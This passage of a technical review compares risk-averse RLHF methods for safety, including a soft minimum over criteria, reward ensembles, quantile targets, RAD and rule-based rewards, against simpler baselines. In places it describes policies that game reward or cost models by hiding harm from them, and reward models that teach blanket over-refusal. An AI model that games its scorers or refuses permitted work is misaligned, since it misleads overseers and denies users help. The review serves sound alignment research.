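This combined score approaches the average as $k$ approaches zero and the lowest score as $k$ grows. It is the certainty equivalent of an equal mixture of the criteria under exponential utility, meaning the guaranteed score that would be valued the same as the mixture, so a conflict between criteria lowers it.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, with five runs for each method. They tested them on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with scoring rules that its developers checked against physicians' preferences. These are the average results for the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters.

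| Training score | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of standardized criteria | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Weighted total of raw marks | 0.232 | 0.039 |
| One overall score from the judge | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| Lowest criterion | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Soft minimum | 0.254 | 0.217 |

The soft minimum clearly beat the average of the standardized criteria. Its lead of 0.012 over one overall score could be due to chance, given how much the runs varied. Its main advantage was losing less of its peak performance by the end of training.

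Standardizing the marks cancels any importance weights applied beforehand, so an "essential" criterion counts no more than an optional one. Montero and colleagues instead applied the weights after standardizing and took a plain average. In a single run with a seven-billion-parameter model, this simpler change worked about as well as the soft minimum by the end, with a final score of 0.213 against 0.204, though its peak was lower, at 0.213 against 0.230.

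HealthBench measures accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and instruction following. Montero and colleagues report no separate measure of harm and didn't test jailbreaks, though better medical answers may well be safer.

Standardizing within a group could even make a policy less safe. Suppose 15 of 16 answers to a harmful request comply and one refuses, and the only criteria are helpfulness and harmlessness. Each answer passes one criterion and fails the other. Because most of the group fails harmlessness, each compliant answer gets a standardized score of only −0.26 for it, whereas the refusal gets −3.87 for helpfulness. With $k = 2$, the soft minimum is about −0.06 for each compliant answer and −3.5 for the refusal. A plain average would give all of them 0. If 15 answers refused and one complied, the compliant answer would get the −3.5. The rule penalizes the rarer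 failure more, as ranking by worst rank did in the theoretical example, so it would reinforce whatever the starting model usually does.

Montero and colleagues also checked how much influence an unreliable judge gets. When they flipped half of one criterion's marks at random, the lowest-score rule gave that criterion 2.1 times the weight it would have had under equal weighting, and the soft minimum gave it 1.2 times. HealthBench scores changed by less than 0.01, so the extra weight did no visible damage. But the errors were random, so a policy could not learn to exploit them, as it might with a judge who consistently objects to long answers.

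### Ensembles address a different error

Researchers have more often trained policies with ensembles, sets of reward models trained for the same purpose. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested two cautious scores: the lowest in the ensemble, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Both consistently reduced overoptimization in reinforcement learning and did better than a single reward model. The study used a larger reward model in place of human judgment.

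The benefit seems to depend on how poor the reward models are. *Helping or Herding? (2023)* compared training on an ensemble's average with training on the average minus the standard deviation. On helpfulness prompts, with the largest reward models and the weakest drift penalty, subtracting the standard deviation lowered the policy's score slightly, from 2.56 to 2.48. With the smallest reward models and a somewhat stronger drift penalty, it raised the score from 0.04 to 0.24. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles (2024)*, an uncertainty penalty eliminated the overoptimization that remained when a summarization policy was trained on an ensemble's average.

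Such gains don't carry over to jailbreaks caused by hidden context. If ordinary training ranks a harmful answer first because helpfulness judges liked it, an ensemble trained on the same kind of data will tend to rank it first too. Taking the lowest score won't change a ranking that all the members share. An ensemble can help only when its members happen to rank answers differently, for example when a harmful answer is of an unfamiliar kind.

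In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct partly on HH-RLHF prompts, which could have revealed a safety effect, but they did not test the model on harmful requests. Their reward model had five parts, and the reward combined the score from the most confident part with the lowest of the five scores. After 800 steps, average accuracy on tests of knowledge, reasoning, arithmetic and similar skills was 2.0 to 2.4 percentage points higher than with the most confident part alone, depending on the mix of the two scores.

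Their analysis also suggests a simpler explanation, that some of the improvement may come from training the policy less strongly, which a larger drift penalty would also do. The lowest of five scores varies less between responses than any one part's score, and a reward that barely varies has little effect on the policy.

Two later studies come closer to measuring judgments about harm, but neither isolates them. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (2025)* penalizes uncertain rewards and uses an AI judge whose instructions list safety as one of five criteria. The judge compares responses overall, so a win could come from any of the five. A penalty weight of 10 worked best, while a weight of 50 stopped the policy from learning a stable strategy.

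In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) asked language models to act as a diverse population and give each text a range of scores, wider where people would disagree. These ranges resemble a spread over judgments, but the models were rating aesthetic value. The researchers trained 80 policies with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model and 80 with a penalty that grew with the variance of the predicted score. With Mistral-7B as the policy and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, 36% of the policies trained with the usual penalty ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 7% of those trained with the variance penalty. The two groups had almost identical average scores. Both the training scores and the final evaluation came from the same judge's ranges.

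Their method keeps a policy close to its starting model wherever judges disagree, which isn't the same as avoiding answers that some judges find harmful. The ideal policy in their analysis is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)}\right).$$

If an answer scores −1 and $\beta = 1$, a variance of 1 multiplies its original weight by 0.37, but a variance of 4 multiplies it by 0.78. A bad answer that judges disagree about therefore loses less probability than an equally bad one they agree about. This problem didn't arise with the prompted judges, whose scores ran from 1 to 100. But on a scale with negative scores, training would do less to discourage a harmful answer that the starting model already gave if judges disagreed about it.

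## Chat experiments that reshape the distribution of harm scores

Chaudhary and colleagues' risk-averse RLHF trains on the worst-scoring share of a model's outputs. Two newer methods instead let developers set requirements for the distribution of scores. Quantile-Guided Alignment sets targets at chosen quantiles, and RAD compares the distribution with the starting model's. Both methods address how scores vary across outputs, not across judgments.

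### What a limit on the average allows

Both methods are designed to address a weakness of ordinary training, which uses only averages. Safe RLHF, the baseline for RAD, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate *cost model* for harm, where a higher cost means a more harmful answer. It then trains the policy to maximize average reward while keeping average cost below a limit. As Liu and colleagues point out, very safe answers can then offset harmful ones. If the limit is −10, a policy meets it when 95% of its answers have a cost of −12 and the other 5% have a cost of +28.

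### Setting a target at one quantile

*Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents Quantile-Guided Alignment, a method that lets a user choose a quantile of the reward and how much to improve it there. The user can set targets for one reward or several, for example better harmlessness at the 5% quantile and better helpfulness at the median. An extra term in the reward enforces the targets.

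The standard way to build such a term is to restate the target as a probability. Ties aside, the $\tau$-quantile of the reward is at least $t$ exactly when no more than a share $\tau$ of answers score below $t$. Training can then charge a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each answer below the threshold:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x,y) < t\}.$$

$\lambda$ rises when too many answers fall below $t$ and falls when fewer do than the target allows. Suppose ordinary training with a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ leaves 5% of the answers to a prompt below the threshold, and the user will accept only 1%. In the exact solution for the best policy, a penalty of $\lambda$ on low-scoring answers multiplies their odds by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$. Reducing the odds from 5:95 to 1:99, a factor of 5.2, requires a $\lambda$ of about 0.165.

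Once $\lambda$ has settled, this is the same as ordinary training on a reward with a step in it, a form of reward shaping. A developer who guessed the right penalty would get the same policy. Starting from a quantile lets the user state the acceptable share of bad answers and have the penalty set during training. The penalty is the same for an answer just below the threshold as for a catastrophic one, so a user who cares about the difference needs another target at a lower threshold.

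Wang, Du and colleagues tested their method on conversation and code generation. They report that it significantly improved quality at the targeted tails while maintaining overall performance. This is evidence that a developer can improve the bad end of a distribution without losing much elsewhere. But the targets apply to reward scores, so meeting them is evidence about harm only to the extent that those scores reflect harm.

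### Lower costs at every quantile

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAD, short for Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance. RAD is meant to produce a policy whose costs are lower than the starting model's at every quantile, not just on average. Here are invented costs for five answers from each of three models.

| Model | Costs, from lowest to highest | Average |
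|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −2, 0, 1, 3, 8 | 2 |
| Policy A | −3, −1, 0, 2, 5 | 0.6 |
| Policy B | −6, −5, −4, −3, 13 | −1 |

Policy A has a lower harm score than the starting model at all five positions. One distribution has *first-order stochastic dominance* over another if its quantiles are at least as high everywhere. The starting model's scores therefore dominate A's, which means A is safer, since higher scores indicate more harm. Policy B has the lowest average score, but its worst answer is more harmful than any of the starting model's, so neither of those two distributions dominates the other.

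Dominance is all or nothing, so RAD uses a measure of how far the new policy has improved. If $Q_{\text{ref}}$ and $Q_\pi$ are the cost quantiles of the starting model and the new policy, training requires

$$\mathcal{L}^w(\pi) = \int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q),\,0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

where the weights $w(q)$ say how much each quantile matters and $\kappa$ is the improvement demanded.

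This requirement alone doesn't enforce dominance. With equal weights, A improves by 1.4 and B by 4, because the formula counts B's four better answers and treats its one worse answer as zero. If $\kappa$ is 3, B passes and A fails. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if the opposite gap, where the new policy is worse, falls to zero. They say it typically approaches zero by the end of training.

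Weighting the tail deals with B. If all the weight goes to the worst fifth of answers, A improves by 3 and B by nothing. Weights of this kind also define *spectral risk measures*, which are weighted averages of the cost quantiles:

$$\rho_w = \int_0^1 w(q)\,Q(q)\,dq.$$

The weights must add to one and can't decrease toward the harmful end. Equal weights give the ordinary average, and putting all the weight on the worst tenth gives CVaR at a risk level of 10%. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the fall in any spectral risk measure equals $\mathcal{L}^w$ minus the opposite gap with the same weights. For policy B with equal weights, this gives 4 − 1 = 3, which matches the fall in its average cost from 2 to −1.

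RAD also pools costs across prompts. Suppose the starting model's answers to two prompts have costs of 5 and 0, and the new policy's answers have costs of −1 and 4. Sorted, the costs fall from 0 and 5 to −1 and 4, an improvement at both positions, even though the answer to the second prompt has become more harmful, rising from 0 to 4. Liu and colleagues' CVaR objective avoids this because it is computed from the worst answers to each prompt separately.

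### From quantiles to a reward for each answer

To train on this requirement, RAD must turn a property of the whole distribution into a signal for individual answers. It samples answers from both models, scores them with the cost model, and computes the quantiles $q_1, \dots, q_N$ of each set of costs.

The equal-weight version of $\mathcal{L}^w$ is also the solution to an *optimal transport* problem, in which the goal is to move probability from one distribution to another with the smallest total penalty. Here, moving probability from a new cost $x$ to an old cost $y$ incurs a penalty of $y - x$ if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The best plan can change abruptly when a quantile moves slightly, which makes the gradient unreliable. RAD therefore adds a small bonus for spreading the plan out. The problem then has a single solution that changes smoothly, which the Sinkhorn algorithm finds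 by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table.

The solution shows how much the measure would improve if each quantile fell slightly. Call that amount, multiplied by the quantile's weight, $g_i$. The training signal for an answer with cost $c(x,y)$ is then

$$\tilde r(x,y) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,\mathbf{1}\{c(x,y) \le q_i\},$$

where $\tilde r$ is the helpfulness reward minus the drift penalty, and $\lambda$ rises while the policy falls short of $\kappa$. An answer earns something for each quantile that its cost doesn't exceed.

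This signal reflects an answer's rank more than its cost. The exact derivative of a quantile involves dividing by the density of costs at that point, and RAD leaves the density out because it is unknown. If the new policy is better at every quantile and the weights are equal, then, ignoring the smoothing, every $g_i$ is $1/N$ and the sum is the share of the policy's quantiles that are at least as high as this answer's cost. The worst answer in a batch gets the same signal whether its cost is 13 or 130. With CVaR weights, all answers outside the worst tenth get the same bonus, and within the worst tenth the bonus shrinks as answers get worse. Ordinary preference learning loses information about severity in a similar way.

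The smoothing also matters little for quantiles where the new policy is much worse than the starting model. Their $g_i$ is close to zero, so the signal does almost nothing to improve them.

### Harm and helpfulness by the training scorers

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, an open three-billion-parameter model, on the Alpaca set of instructions and example answers. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, which has separate comparisons for helpfulness and harm. They then trained policies from the same fine-tuned model with Safe RLHF and with seven weightings of RAD, using three random seeds.

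To make the two methods' demands comparable, the experiments used a limit of −10 for Safe RLHF and a $\kappa$ of 10 for RAD, because the starting model's average cost was about zero.

The same cost and reward models scored the answers to BeaverTails test prompts, so no independent judge evaluated them. In the table, the share of weight on the worst tenth follows from each weighting's formula and settings, and ± is the standard deviation across seeds.

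| Training method | Weight on worst tenth | Safe answers | Helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | 55% | – |
| Safe RLHF | 10% | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal | 10% | 92% ± 5 | similar |
| RAD, Wang | 14% | 96% | similar |
| RAD, linear | 19% | 94% ± 3 | lower |
| RAD, power | 27% | 96% ± 1 | similar |
| RAD, exponential | 27% | 96% ± 1 | similar |
| RAD, around the 90% quantile | 41% | 88% ± 10 | lower |
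| RAD, CVaR | 100% | 97% | lower |

Every method that limited harm greatly reduced the share of unsafe answers. Safe RLHF cut it from 45% to 7%, and the best version of RAD cut it to 3%. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that RAD consistently gives more safe answers than the baselines, but the versions with equal weighting and with weighting centred on the 90% quantile did slightly worse than Safe RLHF. All versions of RAD got higher helpfulness scores than fine-tuning alone.

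As intended, the CVaR version's worst answers were less harmful than Safe RLHF's, but its ordinary answers were somewhat more harmful and it was somewhat less helpful. Its average harm score over the worst tenth of answers was lower by more than five times the standard deviation between seeds. Its overall average was higher, by about 9% of the reduction that Safe RLHF had achieved.

The evidence of a better tail is weaker for the other weightings. The Wang and exponential versions improved their own spectral risk measures relative to Safe RLHF by about two standard deviations. The equal and power versions improved theirs by about one standard deviation or less, and the other two got slightly worse.

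The two methods also use different training algorithms. Safe RLHF trains a *critic*, an additional network that predicts how well an answer will turn out, whereas RAD compares two sampled answers to each prompt. RAD with equal weights is a useful control for this difference because, when it improves on the starting model at every quantile, its requirement is identical to a limit on the average harm score. It gave about as many safe answers as Safe RLHF did, which suggests that the tail-weighted versions didn't benefit from the change in training algorithm.

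### Harmful requests from outside the training data

The more informative test used HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from many categories of risk. Chittepu and colleagues had not used it to train or select any of the models. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which also had no part in the training, compared two models' answers to the same request and picked the less harmful one or declared a tie.

All the RAD versions beat fine-tuning alone, winning 67% to 77% of comparisons and losing 11% to 25%. Safe RLHF did almost as well, with 68% wins and 12% losses. Robustness to unfamiliar requests therefore came mostly from having a limit on harm, whether or not that limit covered the tail.

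The head-to-head results against Safe RLHF are much closer. The last column is the win rate minus the loss rate. Its standard deviation follows from those of the win, tie and loss rates, because the three rates always add up to 100%.

| RAD weighting | Win | Tie | Loss | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% | −1.8 ± 3.4 |
| Wang | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% | −0.8 ± 9.1 |
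| Linear | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% | +5.3 ± 14.5 |
| Power | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% | +9.7 ± 4.6 |
| Exponential | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% | +8.1 ± 5.9 |
| Around the 90% quantile | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% | +7.8 ± 11.4 |
| CVaR | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% | +3.7 ± 14.3 |

The rows are ordered from least to most weight on the worst tenth of costs. The margin rises until about a quarter of the weight is on the worst tenth, then falls. This may be because some weight on the worst costs helps with unfamiliar requests, but a policy trained only on its worst tenth learns from too few answers. The power and exponential versions, which did best here, also scored about the same as Safe RLHF on helpfulness.

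With three seeds, though, none of the seven margins would pass a t-test at the 5% level. Even the power version's 95% interval runs from about −2 to +21. Five margins in the same direction are weaker evidence than they seem, because all the versions were compared with the same baseline. Chittepu and colleagues report rates but not the number of HarmBench prompts, so readers can't work out how much of the variation comes from the choice of prompts.

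GPT-4o-mini judged which answer was less harmful, not whether either was acceptable, so a model could win by refusing more firmly than a rival that had also refused. The test doesn't reward helpfulness, so a policy that refused everything would do very well, and the BeaverTails helpfulness scores don't test whether a model refuses harmless requests. Chittepu and colleagues also don't describe using automated attacks, which rewrite a harmful request until a model complies, so the results apply more to unfamiliar harmful requests than to determined jailbreaking.

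### Why one scorer's tail isn't a count of objections

The training cost model and GPT-4o-mini ranked the versions of RAD quite differently. CVaR had the most safe answers according to the cost model but came fifth of seven on HarmBench. The version centred on the 90% quantile had the fewest safe answers according to the cost model but came third on HarmBench. Noise and the change of prompts could account for much of the disagreement, but it is still a reason not to treat the tail of the cost model's scores as a measure of harm in general.

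A policy can lower its predicted costs by becoming safer or by producing harmful answers that the cost model misses. Suppose people would object to 100 of a policy's 1,000 answers, and the cost model flags 70 of those. After further training of the policy, the cost model flags 30. If the other 40 have become harmless, people now object to 60 answers. If they are still harmful but the cost model no longer recognizes them, people still object to 100. The unsafe rate measured by the cost model falls from 7% to 3% in both cases.

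Even a cost model that the policy hasn't exploited gives each answer only one number. An answer that one person in ten finds dangerous can therefore get a low cost and fall well outside the tail, so these methods do nothing extra to discourage it.

In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) address part of this problem by calibrating the tail of automatic scorers against human ratings. Developers use these scorers to find toxic or offensive outputs because human ratings are expensive, but the scorers can disagree with people. Liu and colleagues suggest a direct check on training that targets the tail, in which people score several answers to each prompt and researchers average the worst scores. Applied to RAD and Safe RLHF, this check would show whether people notice the improvement in the worst tenth of costs. To measure disagreement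 between raters as well, researchers would need several people to rate each answer and would have to keep their ratings separate.

### The case for targeting rare bad outputs

A deployed chatbot does much of its damage through occasional bad answers. A service that gives ten million answers a day and goes badly wrong in 0.1% of them produces 10,000 bad answers daily, and making the other 99.9% even safer doesn't help the people who receive the bad ones. People also tend to agree about the worst cases, such as working instructions for a weapon, so a developer can identify these as harmful without a distribution of judgments. The developer does need a scorer that detects them and a training method that keeps their scores from being obscured by averaging. RAD and Quantile-Guided Alignment address that problem more directly than training on a low quantile of predicted judgment, which still averages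 over the policy's answers.

This is a good argument for limiting the tail of a policy's outputs, but the published experiments concern much more common failures. RAD's CVaR version targets the worst tenth of costs, and its policies still gave unsafe answers to about 3% of the BeaverTails prompts. Rarer failures are hard to train on because few appear in a batch. RAD pools answers across GPUs to get more samples for its quantiles, but most batches will still lack a failure that happens once in 10,000 answers.

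Such failures are also hard to measure. If a researcher samples 1,000 answers and finds no harmful ones, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% with 95% confidence, or 30,000 harmful answers a day for the same service. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, the researcher would need about 30,000 answers without a failure, and a scorer reliable enough not to miss one.

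## Comparisons with refusal training, reward shaping and other simpler methods

Developers can also make a language model safer with simpler methods, such as training it on examples of refusals, reducing its reward for harmful outputs, collecting more judgments about harm, or training it on harder prompts. Few studies of low quantiles or worst outputs compare their results with those of these simpler methods, so it is unclear how much of the reported gains depends on risk aversion.

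### A low quantile is a penalty on spread

If the predicted scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, all the cautious scores have the same form:

$$q_{0.01} = \mu - 2.33\,\sigma, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_{0.10} = \mu - 1.75\,\sigma, \qquad -\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda R}] = \mu - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sigma^2.$$

The choice between a quantile and CVaR matters little here. The average of the worst 2.5% lies 2.34 standard deviations below the mean, almost exactly at the 0.01-quantile. Exponential utility differs more, because its penalty grows with the square of the standard deviation $\sigma$. With $\lambda = 2$, its penalty is smaller than the 0.01-quantile's until $\sigma$ reaches 2.33, and larger after that.

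A policy trained on any of these scores still maximizes an average. Only the reward has changed, by a fixed rule, so this is reward shaping. Putting $\mu - k\sigma$ into the exact solution for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-k\sigma(x,y)/\beta}\big]\, e^{\mu(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Ordinary training on the mean would produce the same policy if the starting model had been less likely to give disputed answers. In the earlier example, where the jailbroken answer had a standard deviation of 1.2 and the safe one 0.5, the penalty cuts the jailbroken answer's odds to a fifth of what they would be without it when $\beta = 1$.

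Now suppose the spread has a constant part $a$, a part that grows with harm $h$, and a part $d$ for everything else people dispute, so that $\sigma = a + bh + d$. The 0.01-quantile is then

$$\mu - 2.33a - 2.33\,b\,h - 2.33\,d.$$

The constant doesn't affect rankings, so if $d$ is zero, an explicit harm penalty $\mu - wh$ with $w = 2.33b$ ranks all answers in the same order as the low quantile. Otherwise, the low quantile also penalizes harmless differences in length, format or taste.

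To tell the two penalties apart, researchers need answers where harm and disagreement don't coincide.

| | Judges disagree | Judges agree |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Both penalties apply | Only the harm penalty applies, as with a dangerous drug dose that everyone finds helpful |
| Harmless | Only the spread penalty applies, as with a divisive joke | Neither applies |

Testing whether the predicted spread in ratings adds information that a harm penalty lacks would require several ratings of each answer and a separate expert label for harm. The spread would add such information if it still helped to identify harmful answers after accounting for the mean and a harm score. The 187 jailbreak pairs can't be used for this test because they include no harmless answers that people dispute.

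Training on a policy's worst outputs is also close to reward shaping. Leaving the drift penalty aside, CVaR can be written as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_c \Big\{ c - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c - R,\,0)\big] \Big\},$$

and the best $c$ is the $\alpha$-quantile. Once $c$ settles, the policy is maximizing the average of $\min(R, c)$, an ordinary reward with a cap. The only difference from a cap chosen by hand is that this one moves as the policy changes.

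### A few hundred refusals

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers, mostly refusals, to 20,000 general instructions. Without these examples, LLaMA-7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions they checked by hand. With 500 to 1,000 examples, a harm-scoring model rated its responses substantially less harmful, and its results on general benchmarks didn't drop. They tested only direct requests and expected expert attackers to find jailbreaks that still worked.

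Later results suggest that refusals alone give limited protection. In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024), attacks succeeded 70% of the time after training with 100 safe examples and 60% of the time with 1,000. Training on 1,000 unsafe answers, with a loss that pushes the model away from them, reduced the rate to 20%. The percentages are consistent with a test of only about 46 prompts, so the drop from 70% to 60% could be due to chance, but the gap between 60% and 20% is too large to be. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that a model trained to give a fixed refusal declined 76% of unsafe prompts and 9% of safe ones.

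Refusal training might explain much of the improvement that Chittepu and colleagues saw when they limited harm, since their starting model had learned only from general instructions. But it can't explain why RAD did slightly better than Safe RLHF, because both started from that model. The nearest published comparison is in Chaudhary and colleagues' toxicity experiments, where models continued a text instead of answering a request. On the most toxic prompts from the Jigsaw dataset of online comments, where a higher score means less toxic output, fine-tuning on non-toxic text scored 0.53, ordinary RLHF 1.69 and risk-averse RLHF 2.06, so imitating good examples doesn't explain the gain from risk-averse RLHF. No one appears to have compared a chatbot trained on a low quantile with one trained on refusals.

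The fall in pairwise jailbreak rate to 13.4% can't come from refusal training, because the test didn't involve a policy. But a crude bonus for refusals might do even better on that test. A developer could add five points to the standard reward model's score whenever a response apologizes and declines. If most of the 187 safe answers are refusals, this would bring the jailbreak rate close to zero and barely change helpfulness accuracy. Refusals are easy to detect, and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites a study in which simple text matching came close to human judgments of whether a response was a refusal.

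Such a reward model would teach a policy to refuse everything, yet it could beat the 0.01-quantile on both of the published measures.

### An explicit penalty for harm

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a method developed at OpenAI that adds a safety term to a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

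Most of the features $\phi_i$ are a language model's estimates of the probability that a simple statement about the response is true, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user". The researchers fit the weights $w_i$ to a target order. For a request that the model should decline, this order puts a brief refusal first, then a judgmental refusal, then compliance. For a request that only sounds dangerous, it puts compliance first.

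They compared this with training on helpfulness alone and with adding safety rankings from experienced annotators. The first two columns of the table show judgments by human evaluators who didn't know which model wrote each answer. The third uses Llama Guard 2, an automatic safety classifier, on real users' unsafe prompts from WildChat. The last uses safe prompts from XSTest, a test of over-refusal.

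| Training | No unsafe content | No over-refusal | Safe on WildChat | Answered on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 85.7% | 99.5% |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 98.8% | 95.5% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.2% | 99.5% |

The rules achieved most of the safety gain with little increase in over-refusal. Without the rules, safety improved only moderately when Mu and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on ideal refusals and other ideal answers, then ran reinforcement learning on helpfulness alone.

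A harm penalty could explain the fall in the pairwise jailbreak rate, because it can change which of two answers ranks higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues could have checked this without new training by using their separate helpfulness and harmlessness models to score answers with $r_{\text{help}} + w\,r_{\text{harm}}$ for a range of weights $w$. If some weight gave a jailbreak rate below 13.4% and helpfulness accuracy above 66.2%, the weighted sum would beat the low quantile on both measures. They report no such result.

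When the spread being considered is over a policy's outputs, the comparison with Safe RLHF suggests that limiting average harm can account for most of RAD's improvement over fine-tuning alone.

*Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares a risk-averse method with SACPO, a risk-neutral one that also uses separate harmlessness labels. It reports that specificity, the share of safe cases correctly left unflagged, rose from 23% to 49%, while recall fell from 83% to 81%. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method's risk measure to each token's drift from the starting model, so it doesn't test caution about disagreement among judges.

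An explicit penalty covers only the harms that someone has specified. The rules that Mu and colleagues tested cover erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, so they wouldn't penalize bad medical advice. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) also warns that every added term gives the policy something new to exploit. A penalty on predicted spread has the same problem, since the policy can move toward answers whose spread the reward model underestimates.

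### Caps and curves on the reward

Other kinds of reward shaping need no information about harm or disagreement. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose training on

$$r' = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big),$$

where $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a response from the starting model and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry formula, not a standard deviation. The new reward is the predicted chance that the policy's response would beat the starting model's. It rises quickly at first and levels off near one, so the policy gains little by pushing an already high score higher.

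Researchers trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with several kinds of reward shaping. DeepSeek-V3 then compared each trained model's responses with the starting model's to produce a win rate adjusted for response length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50% | 4.56 |
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% | 1.26 |
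| Log of the S-shaped function | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| S-shaped function | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the unshaped reward ruined the policy, and a one-line S-shaped formula applied to the reward prevented this. A stronger drift penalty or a fixed ceiling on the reward also helped. Almost any restraint, including a risk-averse method, can therefore look impressive against a baseline with an unshaped reward and a light drift penalty. The S-shaped reward helped less with GRPO, an algorithm that doesn't use a critic.

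This sort of shaping can't explain the pairwise jailbreak result, because any formula that always gives a higher reward to a higher score leaves the order of two answers unchanged. Shaping could explain gains from resisting overoptimization, such as those from ensembles, or the better scores that Montero and colleagues' soft minimum kept at the end of training. Neither they nor Dorka compared their cautious scores with an S-shaped reward.

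The S-shaped reward performed well, but it isn't risk-averse about bad answers. A response three points below the reference gets a reward of 0.047 and one six points below gets 0.002, so training hardly distinguishes bad answers from terrible ones. The logarithmic version separates them, with rewards of −3.05 and −6.00, but it won fewer comparisons. Those comparisons measured general quality, though, and Fu and colleagues don't report a separate rate of harmful answers.

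### More weight on harmlessness

Giving harmlessness labels more weight is the most obvious alternative for a developer whose data mixes two criteria. The published figures give a rough lower bound on how well this could work, because a developer could pick at random, for each comparison, between the standard reward model (25.1% jailbreak rate) and the harmlessness-only one (3.7%). Using the harmlessness-only model 55% of the time would match the low quantile's 13.4% jailbreak rate, but helpfulness accuracy would be 58%, compared with 66.2% for the low quantile.

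Reweighting the training data should do better than picking at random. The harmlessness-only model's chance-level accuracy suggests that harmlessness labels are nearly unrelated to helpfulness on ordinary prompts. Giving them more weight would weaken the helpfulness signal on those prompts without reversing it, so many response pairs might keep their order. On harmful requests, the extra weight would favour the safe answer. A reward model trained with, say, 70% harmlessness labels might match the low quantile, but no one appears to have published that test.

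A small amount of safety data can substantially change a policy's behavior. Mu and colleagues added human rankings that made up about 1% of their reward model's data, and the share of safe answers on WildChat rose from 86% to 99%. The data's composition matters as much as its size. In their first run with these rankings, the policy had a perfect safety score but refused every request in the evaluation that it should have answered. The annotators had supplied too few low-ranked refusals of safe requests for the reward model to learn that refusing can be wrong.

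More safety training can also raise the low end of a score distribution without a risk-averse objective. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, reports that the long tail of low safety scores thinned after RLHF for safety, while the distribution of helpfulness scores stayed about the same. Like Dorka's, these scores come from the scorer used in training, but they suggest that a thinner tail isn't by itself evidence for risk-averse training.

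### More practice on hard prompts

Chaudhary and colleagues' method keeps the lowest-scoring outputs from a batch of different prompts, so it may mainly select difficult prompts. The variance of the scores in a batch has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid x]\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big(\mathrm{Var}[R \mid x]\big).$$

Scores in a batch vary both between prompts and between answers to the same prompt. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with an average score of 2, and half are hard, with an average of −3. If answers to each prompt vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, differences between prompts account for 96% of the variance. If training kept only the lowest 40% of the batch, it would use almost nothing but answers to hard prompts, and almost never an unusually bad answer to an easy one.

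Extra training on hard prompts could explain some or all of the extra reduction in toxicity that risk-averse RLHF achieved compared with ordinary RLHF. Chaudhary and colleagues report their main toxicity results for the most toxic prompts, where such training should help most. They don't report a control that selects prompts by the average score of several sampled answers, then trains on a random answer to each. If toxicity fell just as much in that control, training on the policy's worst outputs would not be necessary for the reduction. This explanation doesn't apply in the same way to Liu, Wu and colleagues' objective, which compares answers to the same prompt.

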